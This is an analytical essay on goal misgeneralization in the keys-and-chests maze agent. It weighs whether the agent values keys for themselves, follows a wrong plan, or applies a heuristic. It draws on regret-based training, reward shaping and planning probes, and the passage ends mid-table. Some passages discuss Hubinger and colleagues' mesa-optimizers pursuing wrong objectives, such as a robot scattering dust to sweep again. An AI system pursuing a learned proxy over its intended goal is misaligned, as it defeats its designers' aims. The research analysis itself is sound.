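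The same agents earned high returns on many-chests levels, so they had learned to navigate and open chests there. To check whether the agents were pursuing keys in the test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the average number of keys in the mouse's inventory over an episode, as a substitute for the proxy reward, which they found hard to define for this game. The average was high where the true return was low, which they took as a sign that the agents could still act capably and had put too much weight on keys.

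The measure is less direct than counting the keys an agent took. Suppose a mouse picks up four keys in its first 20 steps and then gets stuck in a corner until time runs out. It holds 3.6 keys on average, which is more than it could use, although it took only one surplus key. A mouse that alternated between keys and chests would hold about half a key on average. A high average shows that an agent was carrying unspent keys, which could be because it kept collecting them or because it failed to reach a chest.

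The failure does not require key icons in the maze picture, since the new agents had no such icons to chase and still ended up with too many keys and too little reward. The icons may still have made the original agent perform worse.

### Why 10 percent, when 2 percent was enough in CoinRun?

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that larger shares helped further, but they did not test any share between zero and 2 percent, so a smaller one might have been enough.

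One possible explanation is that hoarding loses little reward. A hoarder that still opened its chests, but 40 steps late, would lose about 4 percent of the return in a many-keys level. Such levels make up a tenth of the mix, so its average return would fall by only 0.4 percent, and training would have little to correct. By comparison, a CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses the only reward in the level, so a policy that always missed it in 2 percent of levels would lose about 2 percent of its total reward.

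The two cheese games make this explanation less convincing. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in most training levels, and the proxy is to go to that corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In both games, the agent usually gets no reward if it pursues the proxy in a distinguishing level, yet the shares of these levels needed to prevent the failure differ by a factor of ten.

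| Game | What the proxy costs in a distinguishing level | Share of such levels at which ordinary training did well |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Usually the only reward | 2 percent, the smallest share tried above zero |
| Cheese in the Corner | Usually the only reward | About 10 percent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Usually the only reward | About 1 percent |
| Keys and chests | Delay, plus any chests still shut at the end | About 10 percent |

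So something other than cost must affect the threshold. One candidate is how prominent the proxy is in the agent's observations. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately marked the dish in six channels and the cheese in only one. The extra channels made ordinary training much more likely to fail. When the dish was also marked in only one channel, ordinary training was somewhat robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Training time also matters, though less. When 0.1 percent of levels in the same game were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped failing as it continued past the usual 200 million steps, but with smaller shares even 1,500 million steps brought little improvement.

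There is also a tension in explaining the hoarding by how little reward it lost. If the agents lost only a few percent by opening chests late, training would have put little pressure on the habit, but they would also have scored nearly as well as agents that did not hoard. If they left one chest in three shut, they lost about a third of the reward in each many-keys level. In a 10 percent mix, that is over 3 percent of the total reward, more than a CoinRun agent could lose in a 2 percent mix. The small loss from delay may explain why the habit formed, but it cannot explain both a high threshold and a large loss of reward.

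### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Regret is the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that opens one chest when it could have opened three has a regret of about 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted to know whether training on levels with high regret would correct the failure when many-keys levels were rare.

In theory it should. An agent that sees the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret down to ε or less, the agent loses at most ε in any level, and so at most ε on average in any mix of levels, including mixes it never trained on. A policy that neglects chests for keys cannot meet this standard as long as someone can find the levels where it loses reward by doing so.

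A second program, called the adversary, does that job. It stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and regularly trains the agent on some of them. In one method, prioritized level replay, every stored level comes from the original mix. In another, called ACCEL, the adversary also makes altered copies of stored levels by adding or removing walls and moving the mouse, the keys or the chests. In the main experiments, these edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so ACCEL could make more many-keys levels from one it had already found, but could not turn a many-chests level into a many-keys level.

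Everything depends on the estimate of regret. The agent's own return is easy to measure, but the best attainable return is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of supplying it:

- The oracle estimator calculates the best return exactly, by searching through the possible orders of keys and chests.
- The max-latest estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level during training.

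With the oracle, the adversary picked many-keys levels much more often than they occurred in the mix, and the agents learned to handle them. ACCEL did best, preventing the failure at every share above zero, down to 0.001 percent. At that share, the settings imply that the adversary drew only about 30 many-keys levels from the mix in the whole run. The agent's other experience with plentiful keys came from reusing and altering those levels. In a separate test, the researchers allowed edits that changed the numbers of keys and chests. The adversary could then fill its store with many-keys levels even if the original mix had none.

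With the max-latest estimator, the adversary did not favor many-keys levels, and agents trained with ACCEL did worse than those with ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of chests, which makes a high return by luck unlikely. Suppose an agent opens one of the three chests in a many-keys level and has never opened more. Its estimated regret is zero, but its true regret is about 2. If the same agent once opened three chests in a many-chests level and now opens two on average, its estimated regret there is 1. The adversary would keep the many-chests level and drop the many-keys level, which the agent needed more. ACCEL apparently did worse than prioritized level replay because it could also fill its store with copies of the wrong levels.

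The estimator did better in the simpler cheese mazes, and researchers are still looking for better estimators. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), for instance, includes tests in a maze where the agent needs a key to open a locked door but earns reward only at the goal.

Selecting levels by low return alone, which does not require knowing the best attainable return, worked poorly. The adversary filled its store with levels in which the agent earned nothing, and the agents did poorly even on many-chests levels. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the stored levels for most training mixes.

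### What a low return could mean

As in the original experiment, a low return in many-keys levels could mean that the agent spent its time on keys or that it was bad at finding scarce chests. The failure of the max-latest estimator suggests that trouble finding chests played a part. If an agent had gathered every key and then reliably opened all three chests, its highest return would have been close to the best attainable, and its estimated regret would have been about right. The explanation from Abdel Sadek and colleagues depends on the agents' best attempts falling well short of that return, which they attribute to the scarcity of chests.

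Agents trained only on many-keys levels did well in the test but did not earn high returns on many-chests levels, where keys are scarce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar conditions, and nobody has suggested that these agents had acquired a wrong goal. If unfamiliarity can lower the return when keys go from plentiful to scarce, it can also do so when they go from scarce to plentiful. The high number of keys in the inventory is evidence that unfamiliarity wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show how much of the lost reward was due to each cause.

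Unfamiliar input could also have affected an agent trained only on many-chests levels, which had never held more than three keys. Picking up a fourth gave the agent its first surplus key and also produced a pattern in its inventory channel that had never occurred in training. Its later moves might reflect a continuing pursuit of keys or an erratic response to the unfamiliar input.

The success of mixed training does not favor any of the three readings. If the agent sought keys for their own sake, collecting extra keys would lower its return in many-keys levels, and training would weaken the tendency. If it sought chests but overestimated the usefulness of another key, it would learn from those levels to correct the mistake. If it had no represented goal and headed for any key in view, training would replace that rule with one that earned more. In each case, as many-keys levels became more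 common in training, the agent's return would rise and it would leave fewer keys unspent.

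## First reading: keys became an end in themselves

In the terminal reading, the agent came to seek keys for their own sake. This reading has two versions. In the keys-only version, the agent acts as if each key it picks up were worth 1 and an opened chest nothing. In the mixed version, an opened chest is worth 1 and each key is worth some positive amount, w. With w = 0.1, for example, the agent would give up one chest for eleven keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define their proxy in much the same way, with two weights that add up to 1.

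In both versions, the agent values a key the same however many chests are left, which makes keys an end in themselves. An agent that understood the game and sought keys only as a means would place no value on a surplus key.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the terminal reading has four premises:

1. In training, collecting keys went together with reward.
2. Keys were a denser and easier signal than opened chests, where "denser" means that the signal comes more often.
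3. Training tends to produce agents that pursue such signals.
4. In many-keys levels, the agent capably pursues keys that no longer earn it anything.

Keys correlated with reward because chests always outnumbered keys in training, so a skilled agent's score equaled the number of keys it found. But reaching a chest with a key in hand correlated with reward even more closely, since the reward arrived at that moment. The correlation alone doesn't explain why the agent would become attached to keys.

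In the 2022 revision of their paper, Koch and colleagues suggest density as one possible reason. Whether key pickups were denser than rewards depends on how well the agent played. In a perfect game, pickups and chest openings are equally common. But suppose an unskilled agent reaches three different objects at random in a level with 3 keys and 6 chests. On average it picks up one key and opens 0.5 chests, because a chest it reaches without a key stays shut. So early in training, pickups may have been about twice as common as rewards.

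Keys were also easier to collect than chests, because the agent could always pick up a key by stepping on it but could open a chest only if it already had a key. Since chests were plentiful, the hard part of scoring was finding keys. However, the agent got no reward for picking up a key, so the density of keys could affect training only through something that responded to pickups, such as the critic.

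There is less evidence that training favors dense, easy signals. Koch and colleagues took their list of favorable conditions from earlier theoretical work and did not test them separately. Brown and Young provide some experimental support, but for conspicuous signals rather than dense ones. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and color in small mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

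The agents tended to pursue objects that shared a noticeable feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than color. Their choices were also fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score, the scores predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the pairs they had set aside for checking. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and sometimes made it harder for new ones to form.

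So an early attachment to keys could plausibly have lasted. But in these mazes, reaching the goal ended the episode, so no object was a means to getting another. It is also unclear whether the keys-and-chests agent learned to value keys first. It gets its reward at the chest, so it may well have learned to step onto a nearby chest while holding a key before it learned to fetch a distant key.

The fourth premise is well supported, since Koch and colleagues saw the agent routinely go out of its way for surplus keys. But all three readings are meant to explain this behavior, so it favors the terminal reading only if the other two explain it less well.

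Koch and colleagues list the case under "instrumental goals" and write that the agent "more highly values collecting keys than opening chests". Taken literally, this is the mixed version with w above 1. But their notion of a goal is broad, so they endorse the terminal reading only as a description of the agent's behavior and leave open what happens inside the network.

### Craving calories

Barnett compared the agent to people who crave calories although food is no longer scarce. Koch and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that evolution selects for having descendants, but people mostly pursue things that used to go along with having them, such as food, friendship and love.

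The analogy holds for how the disposition arose. Evolution and training both respond to results, whatever produces them. While food was scarce, craving food and sensibly seeking nutrition led to much the same behavior, and wanting more food than they could use rarely harmed our ancestors. Similarly, the agent could not pick up a useless key in a many-chests level. In both cases, abundance came only after the disposition had formed.

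A commenter on Barnett's proposal pointed out that the reverse also happens. Sunlight and in-person company were abundant for our ancestors and are now scarce for many people, who miss them but don't make much effort to get them. Chests were likewise plentiful in training, so the agent had little need to learn to search for them and may have made little effort when they became scarce.

The analogy is weaker as evidence that keys became an end. Apart from overeating itself, there is good evidence that people want rich food for its own sake. They say so, they eat dessert when they know they have had enough, and they buy sweeteners that contain no calories. People who take a third helping of cake usually aren't mistaken about nutrition. We have no comparable evidence about the agent, which might be wrong about what a third or fourth key will do for it. Saying that it craves keys as people crave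 sugar assumes that the terminal reading is correct.

The mechanisms differ as well. Evolution gave people internal rewards, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste, and people learn from these during their lives. Singh, Lewis and colleagues study this arrangement in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asking which built-in reward functions would lead to evolutionary success across environments. A human craving for food can therefore belong to a reward system separate from any particular eating habit. The keys-and-chests agent got its rewards from the game, and training adjusted its behavior directly. If the agent has anything like a craving, that craving must be part of the same network that chooses its moves.

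### How a means could turn into an end

Reward is what the agent receives at a given step, and value is the reward it can expect from then on. Picking up a key in a many-chests level brings no reward, but the key has value because it will open a chest. If the chest is 10 steps away, the key's value is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99. The key becomes an end if the agent comes to treat this value as a reward in itself, so that a key still has value to the agent when there is no chest to open.

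Training does reinforce moves toward keys before any chest opens. The usual way to do this comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. For each step, the training procedure calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate, and s and s′ are the states before and after the move. If the agent picks up a key and the critic's estimate rises, δ is positive even though r is zero. When the agent later opens a chest, r is 1, but the estimate falls by about 1 because the agent has spent the key, so δ is close to zero. The agent gets credit for the key early, and this credit replaces most of the credit for opening the chest.

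To judge a move, the procedure adds up δ for that step and all later steps, multiplying each later δ by γλ for every step of delay. If λ is 1, undeserved credit for a key cancels out by the end of the episode. But Koch and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so a δ that comes 50 steps later counts for only about 7 percent of its value. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 1 when the agent picks up a key, but the episode ends 50 steps later with the key unused. That move then keeps about 0.9 of the credit, although the key brought no reward.

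Schulman and colleagues point out that a λ below 1 introduces this kind of bias only if the critic is inaccurate. In training, every key had a chest to open, so a critic that valued each key at nearly the reward for one chest would have become accurate as the agent learned to use its keys. The critic may have overrated keys early on, when the agent left many unused. This could have strongly reinforced key-seeking at the start, but it does not show that the agent ended up valuing keys apart from chests. A critic that counts keys would overrate surplus keys in the test, but by then it could no longer change the policy.

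### A bonus paid back and a bonus kept

Reward shaping makes the difference between a valuable means and an end exact. It consists of adding bonuses to a game's reward, usually to make learning faster. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that some bonuses never change which policy is best. They assign each state a number Φ, called its potential, and add

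F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. A bonus that does not have this form may change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

For the chest game, let Φ be w times the number of keys the agent holds. Picking up a key then earns a bonus of about w, holding it costs 0.001w per step, and spending it costs the agent w again. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up such bonuses over an episode of N steps. The total return changes by

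γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ and s_N are the first and last states. The agent starts without keys, so Φ(s₀) is zero. The other term is a bonus for every key still in its inventory at the end, which is a reward for hoarding.

Grześ removes this term by setting the potential of the last state to zero, so that the agent also loses the bonus for unspent keys. In his example, an episode can end in two ways, one of which earns 100 and the other nothing. If the first ending has a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000, then without this change the agent prefers the second ending at any discount factor above about 0.1.

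The table gives the total undiscounted return, including a bonus of 0.5 per key. The invented levels have 3 keys and 6 chests in training, and 6 keys and 3 chests in the test. The agent opens three chests in every case.

| When the agent pays back the bonus | Training: takes 3 keys | Test: takes 3 keys | Test: takes 6 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it spends the key or the episode ends | 3 | 3 | 3 |
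| Only when it spends the key | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Never | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

In training, the agent does best under any of these rules by finding all three keys and using them. In the test, it gains nothing from surplus keys if it always has to give the bonus back, and discounting turns the detour into a small loss. If it keeps the bonus for unspent keys, it gains 1.5 from the same detour. According to the mixed version, the agent acts as if it never had to give the bonus back.

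Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why a bonus that the agent later loses is harmless. For certain learning methods that store an estimate of each action's value, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates. The bonus works like an initial guess about what keys are good for, which experience can correct, so it doesn't give the agent anything new to pursue.

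The table also distinguishes getting keys from having them. If the agent lost the bonus only when it spent a key, and w were above 1, it would lose more than it gained by opening a chest, so it would leave every chest shut. But the trained agent did open chests, and it doesn't seem to mind using up keys. So if it values keys more than chests, as Koch and colleagues write, it must value getting them.

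### A slight confusion with severe results

Treating value as reward can do far more damage than in the chest game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with a three-state example. The agent earns 0 in the common state, −1 in a state called the instrumental goal, and a large reward M in the terminal goal. In the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, the agent can stay indefinitely or move straight to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state. The best policy is always to move on.

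Suppose someone gives the agent a slightly wrong reward function, in which the reward at the instrumental goal is M/20 instead of −1. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.001. A full round takes about 1,002 steps and yields 105 by the wrong reward function, or roughly 0.1 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. By the true reward function, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

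They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely visit the rewarding states but can easily return to valuable states that give little reward. They describe an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. To finish the level, it had to use a ladder to get to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

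Valuing keys for their own sake does limited damage in the chest game because a key disappears from the maze when the agent takes it. The agent will eventually run out of keys to chase, apart from the icons in the inventory. If it values chests at all, it then has good reason to open them.

More importantly, Marklund and colleagues are concerned with reward functions given to an agent, not with goals that form inside one. They attribute the confusion to the way people make choices. Someone may choose vegetables for her later health, and a system that learns a reward function from such choices may treat vegetables as rewarding in themselves. Koch and colleagues gave their agent the correct reward. The theorem would apply to their agent only if training had produced something like a reward function inside the network, with the value of keys mixed into it, and nobody has shown that it did.

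One result that Marklund and colleagues cite even counts against this reading. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. Knox and colleagues found that using the advantage under the best policy as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whereas using the value of states can be disastrous. The keys-and-chests agent trained on estimates of its own policy's advantage, so its training signal resembled the first kind of reward more than the second. However, Knox and colleagues also found that approximate advantages worked poorly as rewards in practice.

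### The agent does open chests

Under the keys-only version, the agent would open chests only by accident. Such accidents could be common, because an agent that has taken every key has nothing left to pursue and might wander into the chests. We cannot rule this out, because the published description gives no baseline for chance openings.

But it is hard to see how a keys-only agent could have survived training. In Barnett's account, such an agent opens chests on its way to the next key. Once it has the last key, it has no reason to go anywhere, so that key will often go unused. In a level with three keys, this would lose a third of the reward, compared with about 1 percent for collecting the keys in the wrong order. Training would therefore have strongly favored using the last key. Cutting episodes short, as Barnett suggests, would have reduced the problem, but it is unclear whether the actual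 time limit did so. The mixed version is more plausible because it allows for an agent that deliberately uses its last key.

### Can the mixed version fit anything?

A critic of the mixed version can object that w can be adjusted to fit many outcomes. If the agent ignores chests, w must be large, and if it makes only short detours, w must be small. The mixed version therefore explains little about why the agent behaves one way rather than another.

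The published behavior is consistent with a wide range of values for w. Suppose again that every object is 10 steps from the next, and that the test level has 6 keys and 3 chests. The agent has opened two chests and holds a key for the third. If opening the last chest ends the episode, the agent can only collect the three surplus keys before then. Collecting them delays the chest from step 60 to step 90, which lowers its discounted reward by about 0.028, but the keys add about 2.8w. The detour is worthwhile if w is above 0.01, so an agent that valued a key at just over a hundredth of a chest would still collect them all.

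If the episode continues after the last chest, the agent can collect both the chest and the keys, and only the order matters. It gains by taking the keys first only if it values a key more than a chest, so w must be above 1. The same observation therefore implies either a weak interest in keys or a very strong one, depending on whether the episode ends at the last chest, which Koch and colleagues do not report.

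The mixed version can still be tested. Once the detours in one set of mazes fix the value of w, the mixed version predicts how far the agent will go for a key in other mazes. For any positive w, it also predicts that an agent that plays well by this standard will take a surplus key one step away when it has time to spare, and will collect the remaining keys after the last chest if the episode continues.

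Koch and colleagues borrow a distinction between reward functions that lead to the same behavior in every possible situation, which no observation can tell apart, and those that agree only in the situations observed so far. A bonus for keys that is always later subtracted makes no difference to the best policy, so no observation can reveal it. If the agent keeps the bonus, however, its behavior in levels with many keys can reveal the difference. The claim that the agent values keys regardless of chests can therefore be tested, even if the existing data constrain w only loosely.

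The mixed version is harder to reconcile with the low return in many-keys levels. A capable agent that values chests at all should open them once it has taken the keys, so the mixed version can explain a large loss only if something else, such as a short time limit, also contributed.

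## Second reading: the agent sought chests by a wrong plan

In the planning reading, the agent has the intended objective but is mistaken about how to reach it. It gathers keys to open chests, but gathers too many because it acts as though it were playing a slightly different game, in which more keys always meant more opened chests.

The agent might falsely believe that every key will open a chest, and so expect a fourth key to earn a fourth reward in a level with only three chests. Or it might work in the wrong order, fetching all the keys before opening any chests.

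### Why one mistake is not enough

Neither mistake explains the behavior well by itself. In an invented test level with six keys and three chests, an agent that correctly plans to use only three keys, but gathers them before opening any chests, will take three keys and then open three chests without ever going after a surplus key.

Suppose the agent expects every key to open a chest but sensibly goes to whichever object is nearest. Once it has opened two chests and holds a key for the third, three keys and one chest remain in the maze. If the objects lie at random, it will reach the chest last only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it will open the chest while some keys are still uncollected. But Langosco and colleagues report that the agent "routinely" took all the keys first.

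An agent that made both mistakes would behave as they describe. The single instruction "get all the keys, then open the chests" also contains both. An agent following it would collect keys until the maze had none left, whether or not it already had enough, and would not need to judge what the fourth key was useful for.

### Why training left both mistakes alone

The belief was true in every many-chests level, because no key was ever surplus. The order of work was usually a small mistake that lowered the return by about 1 percent when all distances are equal, and in some layouts it was the best order. Training therefore provided no signal against the belief and only a weak, inconsistent one against the order.

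The belief is still strange for an agent that could see the whole maze. A person holding three keys and looking at three closed chests would not expect a fourth key to open anything. The network must have failed to use the information in the image.

The timing of the reward is some reason to think that training would have given the agent the right objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. An agent that wants to press the button behaves exactly like one that wants the lamp on. But if the reward arrives only when the lamp lights up, the reward must be for the light. In the chest game, the agent was likewise rewarded when it opened a chest, not when it picked up a key. Hubinger and colleagues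 add that training could still produce either objective, since it selects for behavior and both objectives produce the same behavior.

They also give a reason to expect the wrong objective. An agent that wants only the final result has to work out, while acting, what else would help achieve it. Training can save it this work by making it want those things directly. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes, and who would have to realize that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later to see why it should avoid doing so. But the step from a key to a chest is much shorter, so wanting keys directly would have saved the agent little work.

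### A description from the comments

The forum commenter adamShimi suggested another description of the agent's goal, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". He also asked whether the agent opens every chest when it isn't stuck. His question went unanswered there, since jbkjr and Langosco, who wrote the post, wrote none of its five comments.

He offered this as a description of the agent's objective and did not say its plan was mistaken. But an agent that wanted to open chests and went about it wastefully would behave the same way.

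Taken strictly, his description means that the agent opens no chests until it has every key. But Langosco and colleagues write of "the last chest" or "any remaining chests", which implies that the agent had already opened some. This is easy to reconcile with his proposal, because a chest opens whenever the agent steps on it while holding a key. An agent gathering keys would therefore open the chests in its path without trying to.

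His description and theirs differ mainly on whether the agent opens every chest once it has the last key. The published evidence is mixed. In their screenshot caption, Langosco and colleagues object only that gathering all the keys brings no extra reward and would lower the discounted return. If the agent had usually left chests shut afterward, the lost reward would have been a more obvious objection. But the average return was much lower in many-keys levels, and they write that the agent's strategy fails when chests are "no longer easily available", which suggests that it had trouble reaching them.

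"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that other objectives might also explain its agents' behavior, and says that finding a plausible proxy is enough for its purposes. It tests whether the CoinRun agent was moving right or heading for the wall, but reports no similar test for keys and chests.

The inventory episodes fit adamShimi's description well. If the agent turns to the chests only when it sees no more keys, and it mistakes the icons in the corner for keys, it will never get to the chests. This would explain why the remaining chests stayed shut in those episodes, though not why the agent usually ignored the icons.

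If the agent did want opened chests, it is debatable whether its goals or its capabilities failed. Rohin Shah, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", commented on the same post that he especially liked the CoinRun example, where it was particularly clear that the agent had kept its capabilities but failed in its objective.

### Suboptimality alignment is nearly the reverse

Hubinger and colleagues use "suboptimality alignment" for a system that has the wrong objective but behaves well in training because its reasoning is flawed. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. If it learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning. In the planning reading, the agent also reasons badly, but it has the right objective.

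If the planning reading is right, the agent had the right objective but made mistakes with bad results, a case they explicitly exclude.

| | Suboptimality alignment | Planning reading |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Wrong | Right |
| Effect of the mistake in training | Makes the system behave well | None, or a small loss |
| Effect of correcting the mistake later | Behavior gets worse | Behavior gets better |

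The mistake persists for the same reason in both cases. Training responds to a system's behavior and not to its reasoning, so it puts no pressure on the system to drop a mistake that doesn't lower the reward.

The terminal reading is closer to another of their categories, side-effect alignment, in which a system pursues the wrong objective and achieves the intended one as a by-product. Their example is a robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It keeps the floor clean, but given the chance, it will scatter the dust again to have more to sweep. Both categories apply only to mesa-optimizers, which search for ways to achieve an objective, and nobody has shown that the keys-and-chests agent is one.

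### Can a network without memory have a plan?

A skeptic can object that a memoryless network trained by trial and error may have no plans or beliefs. It may contain nothing that corresponds to a chest the agent will open later.

Hubinger and colleagues offer some support for this objection. Training a network usually takes far more computation than running it, so it often makes sense to use that computation to produce a collection of well-tuned rules. Memory makes it easier for a network to search for a solution, because the network can store intermediate results, but this agent had no memory. However, they point out that a general method for solving mazes can be simpler than a list of turns for one long maze. An agent that had to cope with 100,000 mazes might therefore have learned such a method.

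One could reply to the skeptic that we can attribute plans from behavior. The 2021 paper attributes a goal to the agent because doing so helps predict its moves, and we could attribute a plan for the same reason. But moves depend on goals and beliefs together. Someone who keeps buying umbrellas may like umbrellas or may expect rain, and we can't tell which from the purchases alone.

The other reply is that the network could work out its plan afresh from each picture. Even a two-stage plan needs no memory here, because the picture shows which stage the agent has reached. Under this plan, the agent should gather keys if there are any in the maze and otherwise go to the chests.

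Researchers have found plans inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error and could solve 97 percent of new levels. They looked for evidence of planning in three steps:

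- They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity where the agent would later walk and push boxes. These did far better than probes that saw only the board.
- They watched the predicted routes develop. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before playing.
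- They edited the internal activity to make the agent take a long route instead of a short one. Depending on the layer they edited, this worked 90 to 99 percent of the time for the agent's own route and 56 to 81 percent of the time for the route of a box. Random edits worked much less often.

This network had memory, as did the Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). That paper traces how the network stores its future moves and identifies part of a learned model of what each move does. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* looks for implicit planning in an agent trained with proximal policy optimization, as the keys-and-chests agent was. But the agent it studies also had memory, which the analysis required.

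There is also evidence from networks without memory. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a residual convolutional network, the same broad type as the keys-and-chests network, to compare with their main network. A probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80 percent accuracy. The predictions didn't improve as the agent kept playing, because the network had to recompute the plan at every step, but they did improve over the first few layers within a single step.

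Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a memoryless network of their own. Edits to its first layer were very successful at changing the route of the agent or a box. The network arrived at a working plan by its tenth layer in two of the four levels they show as examples. These results, which they call preliminary, make it hard to argue that a network without memory cannot plan.

### From a route to an order of work

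Even so, the keys-and-chests agent had less reason to learn to plan. A bad push in Sokoban can lose the level, while taking keys too early usually reduced this agent's reward very little. Bush and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.97, at which a reward delayed by 20 steps loses almost half its value, compared with 2 percent at the 0.999 used for keys and chests.

The agent may also have planned only as far as the next object. Bush and colleagues ran a small test on Mini PacMan, where the agent collects food and avoids ghosts, a task closer to gathering keys than Sokoban is. They found little sign that the network, which had memory, represented its path for the rest of the episode. Probes limited to the next 16 steps worked better, and the agent often seemed to plan a path to a particular target, such as a pill. An agent that plans like this could go from key to key and then from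 chest to chest without ever representing the whole sequence. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also cautions that the evidence of planning in chess and Sokoban is specific to those tasks and covers only a limited number of steps ahead.

It also matters whether a network predicts what its plan will achieve. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as choosing the best of several plans by comparing their predicted outcomes. They found plans in their main network but no mechanism for comparing them, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search. Bush and colleagues lean more towards thinking that their agent evaluates its plans, because it seemed to drop routes that turned out not to work. If the keys-and-chests network planned a route without predicting where it would lead, it had no false belief about surplus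 keys and, at most, put its steps in a bad order.

A network that plans well can still get stuck on a plan that cannot work. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which their main network keeps trying, indefinitely, to put two boxes on the same target. It is more natural to say that this network is trying to solve the puzzle and failing than that it has come to value pushing boxes for its own sake. The planning reading describes the keys-and-chests agent in the same way, as seeking chests by a wrong plan.

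### What would make it more than a redescription

Suppose one agent values a key as much as an opened chest, and another expects every key to open a chest. If nothing the second agent sees can change its expectation, the two will behave almost identically, and it makes little difference whether we attribute their behavior to a belief or a desire. The planning reading is a separate explanation only if the agent's interest in keys depends on chests.

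One sign would be that the agent opens every chest it can reach after gathering the keys, but an agent that valued both keys and chests would do the same. A maze with keys but no chests would be more informative, since an agent that wants keys only for opening chests has no use for them there. Nothing in training would have suggested that chests might appear later, so if the agent collected the keys anyway, a defender of the planning reading who said it expected chests would be inventing a belief to fit the behavior.

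Probes like those Bush and colleagues used could test this reading. If the agent plans to collect keys and then open chests, the probes should detect its planned chest visits while it is still collecting keys. If it also believes that every key will open a chest, the network should predict more openings when there are more keys, even if there are too few chests to use them all. Editing the network to remove those predicted openings should then make the agent lose interest in the keys. If it still collects them, it probably doesn't want them for opening chests.

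## Third reading: a rule of action fitted to scarce keys

In the heuristic reading, the agent neither prizes keys nor plans to open chests. It reacts to what is on the screen in a way that earned reward while keys were scarce. A short rule is enough to illustrate this:

- If a key is within 10 steps, go to the nearest one.
- If no key is that close and the agent holds a key, go to the nearest closed chest.
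- If no key is that close and the agent holds none, go to the nearest key, however far away it is.

The distance of 10 steps is invented. The rule requires no memory, because the current picture shows everything it depends on. It doesn't compare the number of keys with the number of chests or refer to reward.

### The rule in two corridors

Suppose the maze is a straight corridor. The agent starts on square 0 and walks one square per step. The training corridor has 3 keys and 6 chests, and the test corridor has the same layout with keys and chests swapped.

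| Square | 4 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | key | chest | chest | key | chest | chest | key | chest | chest |
| Test | chest | key | key | chest | key | key | chest | key | key |

In the training corridor, the agent first picks up the key on square 4. The next key is 14 squares away, so the agent goes to the chest on square 8 and opens it. It then heads for the key on square 18, passing over the chest on square 12, which it can't open without a key. It opens the chest on square 22, takes the key on square 32 and opens the chest on square 36. It has opened three chests, the most that three keys allow, at steps 8, 22 and 36, and no other order would have been faster.

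The same rule leads to this in the test corridor:

| Step | What the agent does | Keys held | Chests still shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Walks over the first chest without a key, then takes a key | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | Takes a key | 2 | 3 |
| 18 | Opens a chest that lies on the way to the next key | 1 | 2 |
| 22 | Takes a key | 2 | 2 |
| 26 | Takes a key, the first surplus one | 3 | 2 |
| 32 | Opens a chest that lies on the way to the next key | 2 | 1 |
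| 36 | Takes a surplus key | 3 | 1 |
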